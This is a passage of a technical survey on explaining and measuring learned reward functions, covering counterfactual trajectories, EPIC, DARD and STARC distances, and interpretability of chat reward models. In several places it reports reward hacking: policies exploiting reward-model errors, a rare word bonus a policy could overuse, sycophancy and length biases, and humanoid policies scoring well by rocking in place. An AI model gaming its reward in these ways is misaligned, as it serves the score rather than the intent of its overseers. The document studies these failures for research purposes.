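*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, by Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, explains a reward through behaviour. Each explanation is a pair of short trajectories that start in the same state, shown with the average reward for each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves gets +2. A reader might guess that the reward penalizes swerving, then check that guess against more pairs.

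A computer can generate endless pairs of trajectories, so the method scores each pair on six criteria and combines the scores in a weighted sum. A good pair has a large difference in reward between two similar, short trajectories. It starts where the policy strongly prefers some actions, and it differs from the pairs already shown. Its alternative trajectory also earns a high reward, as a trained policy's would. Wehner and colleagues tested two ways of finding high-scoring pairs against a random baseline. One was a tree search over possible action sequences. The other made the agent deviate from its original path for a few steps, then let the policy continue.

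They tested the explanations on a reward learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a small grid representing a burning building. The true reward was 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. In place of a human reader, a neural network learned to predict the rewards from 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-written features such as the distance to the nearest person. They measured how informative the explanations were by how well the network's predictions correlated with the learned reward on new pairs from all three methods. The exact figures come from an earlier thesis, Wehner (2023), *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*.

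| Method | Seconds per pair | Correlation, average reward of a trajectory | Correlation, difference within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 14.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Deviate and continue | 5.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Choosing the pairs carefully clearly helped. But whichever method produced its training pairs, the network reached a correlation of at least 0.95 on new pairs from that same method. Most of what it learned was specific to the kind of situation it had seen. A person shown only one kind of pair might likewise become confident about the reward and then misjudge it on other kinds.

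The experiment had no human participants, so whether people would learn anything from the pairs is unknown. It also covered only one learned reward in one environment. Wehner acknowledges that studying 800 examples is impractical, but hopes that people would need fewer. Wehner also proposes using counterfactual sentences to explain the reward models of chat assistants, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) has since applied counterfactual tests to such models.

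Shaping is still a problem when the explanation shows trajectories. For the thermostat at 65°, a pair where the room warms by one degree in one trajectory and cools by one degree in the other would suggest a strong preference under the shaped reward and indifference under the original. Preprocessing the reward before generating the pairs might help, but Wehner and colleagues did not combine the two methods.

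Their method also builds trajectories only from actions that are possible in the environment. This keeps the explanations realistic, but it would have hidden the fault in CoinFlipGoal. The three transitions that exposed the fault showed a room with no goal or more than one, which no sequence of actions could produce.

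## Maze navigation: measuring how far a learned reward is from the intended one

In CoinFlipGoal, a researcher had to think of the three altered transitions that exposed the faulty reward. Researchers can also score thousands of transitions with both the learned reward and the intended one, then measure how well the scores agree. EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this while ignoring potential shaping. One of their tests used a maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. EPIC separated good learned rewards from bad ones there, but a bad reward that they built to get a low EPIC distance looked almost perfect in two of three tests.

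### From two reward functions to one number

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by converting each reward R to a canonical form, which is identical for all rewards that differ only by shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states, drawn independently, and A is a random action. E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving s. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so it lowers the average by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. The potential of s′ cancels against the average reward for leaving s′ in the same way. The last term is the same for every transition and removes the constant that remains.

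EPIC then takes a sample of transitions from the coverage distribution and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by 100 makes no difference. The final step converts the correlation to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

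A world with two states and one action is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose γ is 0.5 and all distributions are uniform. Reward A is 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and 0 otherwise. Reward B is reward A shaped with potentials of 0 for state 1 and 2 for state 2.

| Transition | Reward A | Shaping term | Reward B | Canonical A | Canonical B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
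| 1 → 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 → 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

A averages 0.5 for leaving state 1 and 0.25 overall, so its first canonical value is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.375. B averages 1 for leaving state 1 and −0.25 overall, so its first canonical value is 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.375.

The raw rewards have a correlation of 0.88, which would give a distance of about 0.25. The canonical rewards are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0. A third reward, which is 1 only for staying in state 2, has an EPIC distance of 0.75 from A.

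EPIC can also detect differences that don't show in behaviour. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a 3 × 3 grid that have the same optimal policy as long as every move goes as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy for one of the rewards takes a detour that loses 1 point but avoids the risk of losing 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even though watching optimal policies in the reliable grid would suggest that they are equivalent.

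The calculation is also fast. A rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons among five rewards in a simple task. Training policies on the same rewards, with three runs for each, would have taken about four hours.

### What a small distance guarantees

*Regret* is the return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. If R_A is the intended reward and R_B the learned one, with optimal policies π_A and π_B, Gleave and colleagues prove that

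G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

G_A is the expected return under the intended reward, ‖R_A‖₂ measures how large that reward's values are, and D is the EPIC distance. K must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its frequency in the coverage distribution is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given step. If π_B is certain to make a particular transition at step 10, and that transition makes up one in a thousand of those in the coverage distribution, K must be at least 1,000. If the coverage distribution leaves that transition out, no K is large enough, so the theorem gives no bound.

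The theorem's bound applies to any environment with the same states and actions, as long as the coverage is adequate there too, whereas watching a policy in one environment gives no such guarantee about others. But the bound is very loose. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so under uniform coverage K can be as high as 40,000. With γ at 0.99, the bound multiplies the distance by 16 × 40,000 × 100, or 64 million, before counting the size of the reward. Restricting the coverage to the 400 moves that are actually possible reduces this to 640,000. So in practice, only experiments can show whether a distance of 0.03 is small enough.

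The bound also assumes that training finds an optimal policy, so goal misgeneralization can occur even at a distance of 0.

### A good policy from a bad reward

For the maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues learned rewards from synthetic data, so they always knew the true reward. Regression fitted a model to the true reward of each transition. Preference learning used comparisons between pairs of short trajectories. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning used 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations to train a policy that tries to imitate the expert against a reward model that learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. One adversarial reward model received only the state, while another also received the action.

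They then trained new policies from scratch on each finished reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
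| Preferences | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances divide the rewards into a good group and a bad group, and the policies' results in the changed maze divide the same way. Within each group, distance predicts little about how well the policies perform. The preference reward was twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward, yet it trained the best policies in the changed maze, even better than those trained on the true reward. The two adversarial rewards had very different distances but similarly poor results. Rewards saved partway through training give better evidence that distance predicts performance, because their distance and regret rose and fell together.

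The results for the adversarial rewards show that a policy can be a poor guide to the reward that trained it. The policy trained alongside the state-only reward scored −5.43, almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, but a new policy trained on the finished reward failed in the same maze, scoring −27.3. Anyone who judged the reward by watching the first policy would have approved it, but they could have detected the problem from the reward's EPIC distance of 0.404.

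Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversarial rewards are reasonable on the transitions that the original policy makes, but wrong on those that a new policy makes while it is still learning. Their figures support this only partly. The original policy was imitating the expert, so the rewards should be fairly accurate on the expert's transitions, but the distances were 0.520 and 0.930 even with coverage taken only from the expert. That doesn't refute the explanation, because EPIC's averages also include transitions that the expert never makes. Alternatively, the original policy may have learned the route from a reward that kept changing, and a new policy can't learn it from the final version alone. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in both, the original policy's success depended on how training went as well as on the final reward.

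### The Mirage reward

EPIC can miss an error if the sampled transitions don't include it. To demonstrate this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it is higher than at the true goal. The false goal is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. Policies trained on Mirage had returns of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the changed one, about as bad as those of policies trained on the worst adversarial reward.

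The team measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that has a 5% chance of switching between the two at each step.

| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
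| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column. Mirage has the smallest distance under random and expert coverage, because random movement rarely reaches the false goal and the expert has no reason to go near it. The mixed policy often gets around the wall with the expert's help and then strays from the goal, so it reaches the false goal often enough for the error to affect the distance.

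Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the team confined a randomly moving agent to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward had a distance of 0.705, about the same as the state-only adversarial reward, while Mirage again looked almost perfect.

Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. They also point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy on it, can only predict behaviour on the transitions it visits. Unlike a fixed sample, though, training steers the policy towards transitions with high reward, so a policy that discovers the mirage will tend to return to it. The robot-arm team in the second section found its reward model's "delusions" through policies that exploited them.

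### DARD: leaving out impossible moves

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, its averages include moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains no such moves, so a learned reward's output for them is arbitrary. EPIC still uses that output to compute the canonical reward of ordinary moves.

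A reward's values on impossible moves can distort its EPIC distance from the true reward. One test used a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and is random noise on impossible ones. In a game where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, policies trained on this reward did as well as those trained on the shaped reward without noise. But its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.642, close to the 0.71 of an unrelated reward.

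Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the moves in the averages:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that the agent could reach from s by taking action A, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The last term still includes some impossible moves, because S″ is reached from s′ rather than S′, but these are usually much closer to possible ones. Shaping still cancels, and DARD gives a distance of 0 for the reward with added noise.

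DARD's advantage over EPIC also appeared with learned rewards. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, policies trained on a regression reward scored 82.3 and those trained on a preference reward scored 32.8. With random coverage, EPIC gave the two rewards distances of 0.182 and 0.165, so the worse reward looked slightly better. DARD gave distances of 0.050 and 0.064, ranking them correctly.

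But 0.064 is a small distance for a reward that reduced the return by more than half. In the bouncing-balls game, a preference reward with a DARD distance of 0.110 trained policies that did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. An overseer could use these distances to rank rewards within a task, but probably not to set one threshold for all tasks.

DARD needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, though a model learned from data worked nearly as well as the simulator in most of the tests. DARD also needs the environment to stay much the same after deployment, whereas EPIC includes impossible moves partly because a change in the environment could make them possible. In the same maze that Gleave and colleagues used, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD is sensitive to small errors in the reward model when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same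 reward.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), including Gleave, raise more basic objections to EPIC. One is that EPIC's regret bound compares the loss in return with the size of the reward's numbers, rather than with the gap between the best and worst policies. If that gap is 1 unit and the learned reward leads to a loss of 0.9, the loss is 90% of the largest possible, but it looks negligible next to reward values in the hundreds.

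Another objection is that two rewards can be far apart under EPIC and still rank all policies the same way. The two-state world is an extreme case because it has only one action, and therefore only one policy. No reward can change what the agent does there, yet A and the third reward are 0.75 apart.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between rewards. Each distance converts the rewards to a canonical form, divides each by a measure of its size, and measures how far apart the results are. The canonical form removes shaping and differences that average out over an action's random outcomes. In the first section's house, where the heater works half the time, STARC treats a reward for success and a reward for failure as equivalent, but it treats them as different in a house where the heater always works. EPIC gives the same distance for both houses if the coverage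 is the same.

One canonical form that Skalse and colleagues recommend is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is a random outcome of taking action a in state s, and V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. In the two-state world, V(s) equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Every canonical reward is therefore 0, and so is the distance between any two rewards.

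Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the intended reward R₁, and d for a STARC distance. Take any two policies for which the learned reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from π₁ to π₂ can cost at most

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The term in brackets is the difference in return between the best and worst policies, and U is a constant that depends on the environment. This bound covers all policies, which is useful because real training rarely finds an optimal one. There is also a lower bound: for some pair of policies, the switch lowers return by at least a fixed fraction, L, of the same product. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and any other distance with both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

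The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, which may never arise in training. A large STARC distance shows that some training process could go wrong using the learned reward, though a particular policy trained on it may do well.

In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the closest STARC equivalent. DARD barely improved on EPIC, perhaps because random rewards are no less reliable on impossible moves than on possible ones. DARD's advantage is with learned rewards, which the experiment didn't include.

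Distances between rewards are harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself at about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original. This order is correct, so the estimates can rank several candidates. But someone with only one learned reward and an estimate of 0.9 would not know whether the reward was perfect.

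STARC also requires a value function for the chosen policy and access to the environment, or at least the ability to sample what happens after an action. Skalse and colleagues consider this a minor requirement, since anyone who can run reinforcement learning can meet it. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) disagree in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. Estimating a value function can take about as much work as training a policy, and comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that work.

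They also argue that EPIC and DARD work poorly when the sample contains only a small share of all transitions, which is common. In a 10 × 10 grid, an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 different moves, out of at least 10,000 pairs of states. Their own distance, SRRD, also compares one reward with another, but it adds further averages to the canonical form to reduce its sensitivity to missing transitions.

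### The missing reference reward

All these distances need a second reward, and an overseer rarely has the intended one. Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes for it.

A proxy, such as a reward learned from an unusually large set of human judgements, can stand in for the true reward. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. Establishing the 0.05 is difficult because it requires at least some access to the true reward.

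The other is to compare rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in those that form a large cluster. This works only if the methods don't make the same mistakes. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), a comparison of language reward models, found that models with the same base model or developer produced more similar rankings, so a cluster may reflect a common origin.

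Recent work still applies EPIC mostly to simulated tasks that come with a reference reward. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a robot's reward model to minimize its EPIC distance from a reference. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to check reward models that score camera images against a written instruction. Fine-tuning brought these models substantially closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

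*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on how the policy performed. The language model has no access to the reference reward. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, three of the four systems wrote rewards with an average EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. However, being closer to the reference did not predict a better benchmark score, as the correlation between distance and score rank was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of movement tasks. Revising the code generally didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference either.

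Differences between the two comparisons may explain why this result seems to conflict with the maze results. The maze rewards' distances ranged from 0.026 to 0.894, while most of the rewards here were fairly close to the reference. The coverage came only from competent policies, the same kind of narrow coverage that failed to reveal the mirage. EPIC also doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from.

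The same work found that the reference reward can be wrong. Of 67 learned policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much. The only two raters had co-written the paper, but few people would consider rocking in place to be walking. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well on the reference reward for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A learned reward at distance 0 from these references would have the same faults.

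### Applying reward distances to chat assistants

These distances appear to have been used little on reward models that score text, although *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC-like distances and STARC among the ways to evaluate such models. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers reward distances particularly suitable when a dataset contains true rewards. No such dataset covers the full range of things people want from a chat assistant's answers.

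Removing shaping would be the easy part because, as Lambert explains, an assistant's answer doesn't determine the next prompt in training. Without a sequence of states over which to define a potential, the nearest equivalent of shaping is adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that training on pairs of answers leaves this constant undetermined, because it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

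Suppose one model scores two answers to a first prompt at 3 and 1, and two answers to a second prompt at 0 and −2. Another model scores the first pair at 3 and 1 and the second pair at 10 and 8. The raw scores have a correlation of −0.65, which suggests strong disagreement. But after subtracting each prompt's average, both models give 1, −1, 1 and −1, so they agree on which answer to each prompt is better and by how much.

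Coverage would be much harder. Nobody can sample uniformly from all possible answers, and the current assistant's answers may not resemble those it will write after more training. A phrase that earned a very high score but appeared in none of the sampled answers would not affect the measured distance.

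## Chat assistants: reading what a language reward model prefers

There is no reference reward for a chat assistant's answers, so researchers have to study the learned reward model on its own. Some send it carefully chosen answers and look only at the scores. Others trace how the network computes a score. Both approaches have found preferences that no developer intended, but it is hard to show that an explanation of a reward model is true.

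### From a prompt and an answer to one number

A language model reads text as *tokens* (words, word fragments and punctuation marks) and turns it into a long list of numbers, the final activation. Its output layer converts this list into a score for every token that might come next. To make a reward model, engineers usually replace the output layer with a single list of weights, the *reward head*. If h is the final activation after the network has read prompt x and answer y, the reward is

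r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The network then learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Write y⁺ for the answer that the rater preferred and y⁻ for the other one. The usual loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a rater would prefer y⁺. If the model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

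The loss doesn't include why the rater chose an answer, so if the preferred answers tend to be longer, the network can reduce its loss by rewarding length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found that biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases related to the order of answers and the styles of particular language models.

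### Scoring every one-token answer

A researcher can try every possible answer if the answers are short enough. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2 or versions of Meta's Llama 3. The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the answers were all the tokens in each model's vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama.

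One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model's went mostly to fragments of code, but its second-lowest token was "homosexuals". The team suggests that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data, and that the models therefore learned to score them low even in reply to a harmless question. Poor documentation of the data makes this hard to confirm.

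Every model gave most tokens low scores and a few much higher ones. Eight of the ten models also distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, this pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal. The team attributes the pattern to developers asking raters which answer is better and never which is worse, but did not test this by training a model on the opposite question. If the explanation is right, reward models may be least sensitive to differences among bad answers, where they need to recognize harm.

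Common words also tended to score higher, although a reward model is not supposed to measure how common a word is. The effect arises partly because positive words are common in English. After an adjustment for sentiment, the effect remained in eight models for the "worst" prompt but in only two for a prompt about the "best" thing.

The team also compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between the models and the website's users, τ averaged 0.29, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. The users ranked "Universe" first, and the models ranked it 320th on average. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models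 ranked it about 6,591st.

The users were self-selected volunteers who saw pictures as well as words, so a reward model could differ from them without being wrong. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, since all ten scored the same items for the same prompt. The average τ between models was 0.55, which means that two models ranked about 78% of item pairs in the same order on average. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

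Scoring every one-token answer missed longer answers that the model rated far higher. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers, too many to score individually, so the team looked for longer answers with a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. On the small Gemma model, this search found "\*\* LIFE.", where the asterisks are a mark for bold text, which scored 9.4. The best single token scored 4.6 for the same prompt.

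### Preferences that the raters did not supply

In a follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the "love" and "freedom" difference. They used 54 prompts and a psychologists' dictionary that sorts words into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). For prompts about the best thing ever, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. This preference is relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, 3.7 against 2.3 on average. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

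The same difference appears in the Llama and Gemma language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data removes it by training their own reward models from both, with identical data and settings. In one run the difference shrank early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. In two existing reward models from another team, it was still large after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team chose a training method meant to preserve the original model's language abilities.

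This bias comes from the network that the developer started with, so an overseer who read every preference pair would not find its source. The overseer would have to examine the reward model or that network.

### Searching for a rubric that imitates the reward model

A list of top-scoring words says little about how a reward model judges a long answer. OpenAI researchers tried to describe the whole reward in words instead. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, introduced ARGO, which searches for a written rubric under which a language model acting as judge makes the same choices as the reward model. It looks for the rubric that minimizes

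E[ KL( P_RM(y₁ > y₂ | x), P_judge(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) ) ]

Here P_RM is the reward model's probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂, and P_judge is the judge's. The KL divergence measures how far the judge's probability is from the reward model's, and it is 0 when the two agree. If the reward model gives 90%, the divergence is 0.23 when the judge gives 60% and 0.79 when the judge gives 30%.

A language model drafts candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the drafting model more likely to write rubrics like those that scored well. Before the next round, the system rewrites the drafting model's instructions to reflect what worked.

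Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two reward models, each trained on the choices of a different group. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while Population B consisted of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The rubric for Population A put relevance and concrete deliverables ahead of accuracy, and described the deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and using a confident tone. The rubric for Population B favoured short, exact answers and penalized invented details and claims to have done things that the assistant cannot do. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so their preferences don't account for all of the difference between the rubrics.

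For Population A, the judge with a learned rubric picked the same answer as the reward model in about 76% of held-out pairs. Rubrics learned directly from the raters' choices reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out the raters' inconsistencies. Guessing would give 50%, so 76% is about halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. The rubric may be a fair summary of the reward model's main preferences, but it leaves about a quarter of the choices unexplained.

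A rubric with high average agreement can also miss a rare preference. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus for one kind of word, like the creature-word reward in ChatGPT traced in a later section, and the bonus determines which response is preferred in one pair in 1,000. A rubric that omits the bonus loses at most 0.1 percentage points of agreement, so the search gains almost nothing by including it. A policy trained on the reward could still learn to use such words constantly.

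Many rules in the early rubrics for Population B capped an answer's total score if it broke them. Later rubrics dropped most of these caps and let the judge weigh the criteria, and agreement improved. Sodhi and colleagues say the caps were easy to misapply, so they may have been dropped because the judge handled them badly rather than because the reward model works differently. When the judge weighs criteria freely, its own preferences also affect the scores. Sodhi and colleagues don't report agreement for the judge without a rubric, so it is unclear how much the rubric adds.

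The clearest fault they report involves a reward model that compares web pages with the same content but different designs. The rubric ARGO learned for it gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page works. In their example, the reward model preferred a page with a stronger layout but broken buttons. It was trained on human comparisons of appearance, so it had learned roughly what the raters taught it. Using it as the only reward for building web pages would be a mistake, and the rubric makes that easy to see.

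### Rewriting answers to test a stated reason

A rubric can match a reward model's choices without naming the properties that cause them. *RewardExplainer* tests causes directly, using two answers that the reward model has scored differently. A language model proposes reasons for the difference, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." A second language model then makes small edits to add the property to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. A reason passes if both scores move as predicted.

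Researchers then train the explainer to prefer reasons that passed to reasons that failed, so that it proposes better reasons for new pairs. Both reasons in this table passed.

| Prompt | Stated reason | Adding the property | Removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why can cattle fly? | Answers directly before giving context | 0.30 → 3.03 | 7.06 → 5.75 |
| Why are waves always on land? | Invites the user to specify the type of wave | −4.16 → −1.69 | 4.63 → 4.31 |

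The edits don't isolate the stated reasons very well. The weaker cattle answer included the false suggestion that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly". The edit put "No—cattle cannot fly." in front of it, so the score may have risen because the answer became more correct. Removing the property was a cleaner test, since it only moved the correct statement to a later sentence. In the waves example, the new question replaced an irrelevant one about the moon, which may already have been lowering the answer's score.

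After training, 38% to 48% of the explainer's reasons passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without this training, and 19% to 23% for an earlier method that chose from a fixed list of attributes.

If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, 25% of reasons would pass by chance. The true figure could be higher, because almost any change is likely to worsen an unusually good answer and may improve a bad one. The size of the change also doesn't affect the result, so a rise of 0.01 counts as much as a rise of 3. *RewardExplainer* compares its edits with random ones for quality, but not for how often they move the score in the predicted direction.

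In the same paper, a language model that saw only a stated reason and the two answers could pick the one that the reward model preferred in 82% to 92% of cases. Yet more than half of the reasons failed at least one rewriting test. Some of those failures may be due to clumsy edits, but many of the reasons probably describe a real difference between the answers that has little effect on the score. The rewriting is worth doing because it can reveal such reasons.

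The method also helped repair reward models. The team examined cases where the RM-Mistral-7B reward model disagreed with human raters and identified six suspicious preferences, including one for padding and one for precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They added these features to answers that raters had rejected and trained the model to keep scoring those answers below the preferred ones. The model's accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations.

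### Dividing the score among the network's components

A reward model's score is easy to divide among the parts of its network. A language model of the usual design, a transformer, is a stack of layers, each with two components. The attention component moves information between positions in the text, and the other, called an MLP, processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, so for a network with L layers the final activation is

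h = h_embed + Σ (attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ), with ℓ running from 0 to L − 1

where h_embed represents the input token before any processing. *reward-lens* substitutes this sum into the formula for the reward, treating a final rescaling step as part of the weights:

r = w · h_embed + Σ (w · attn_ℓ + w · mlp_ℓ) + b

Each term is one component's contribution, and the terms add up exactly to the score. For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, w is (1, 2) and b is 0. The embedding is (1, 0), the attention component adds (0, 1), and the MLP adds (2, −1). The final activation is (3, 0) and the reward is 3. The embedding contributes 1, the attention component 2 and the MLP 0.

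Dividing the score exactly among components still doesn't show what caused it. An early component might detect a polite answer and write a signal that the reward head ignores, but that a later component reads and responds to by adding 4 points. The early component's contribution is 0 and the later one's is 4, but disabling either would lower the score by 4 points. A component may also contribute 4 points that other components would supply if it were disabled, so disabling it would leave the score unchanged.

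*Activation patching* tests causes by changing the network while it runs. *reward-lens* ran reward models on a preferred answer but replaced one component's output with what the same component had produced for the rejected answer. It did this for all 64 components in each of two 32-layer models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Skywork-Reward has the kind of reward head described above, while ArmoRM scores 19 objectives separately and combines them according to the prompt. These are the three components with the largest values by each measure for a pair of answers about helpfulness, in Skywork's reward units.

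| Rank | By contribution | By effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 31: 5.60 | MLP, layer 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP, layer 30: 1.90 | MLP, layer 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP, layer 29: 0.91 | Attention, layer 0: 6.09 |

The last three layers made the largest contributions, but the first two had the largest causal effects. Patching the late MLPs barely changed the score. A useful attribution method would produce a clearly positive rank correlation between the two measures, but across the 64 components it was −0.445 for this pair. The average over three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

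The experiment covered only one pair per dimension, or six patching runs over the two models. These runs show that contributions can be badly misleading, but not how often they are. The pattern in the contributions is well established, because *reward-lens* computed them for hundreds of pairs. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

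Patching isn't a perfect standard either. Replacing the output of the first layer swaps much of the information about which words the answer contains, so a large effect is weak evidence of what the network values. The effect of 30.31 is also nearly five times the average difference of 6.4 between preferred and rejected answers on this dimension. Mixing two answers' activations may have put the network into a state that no real text would produce. The library includes a check for such states, but the reported comparison used ordinary patching.

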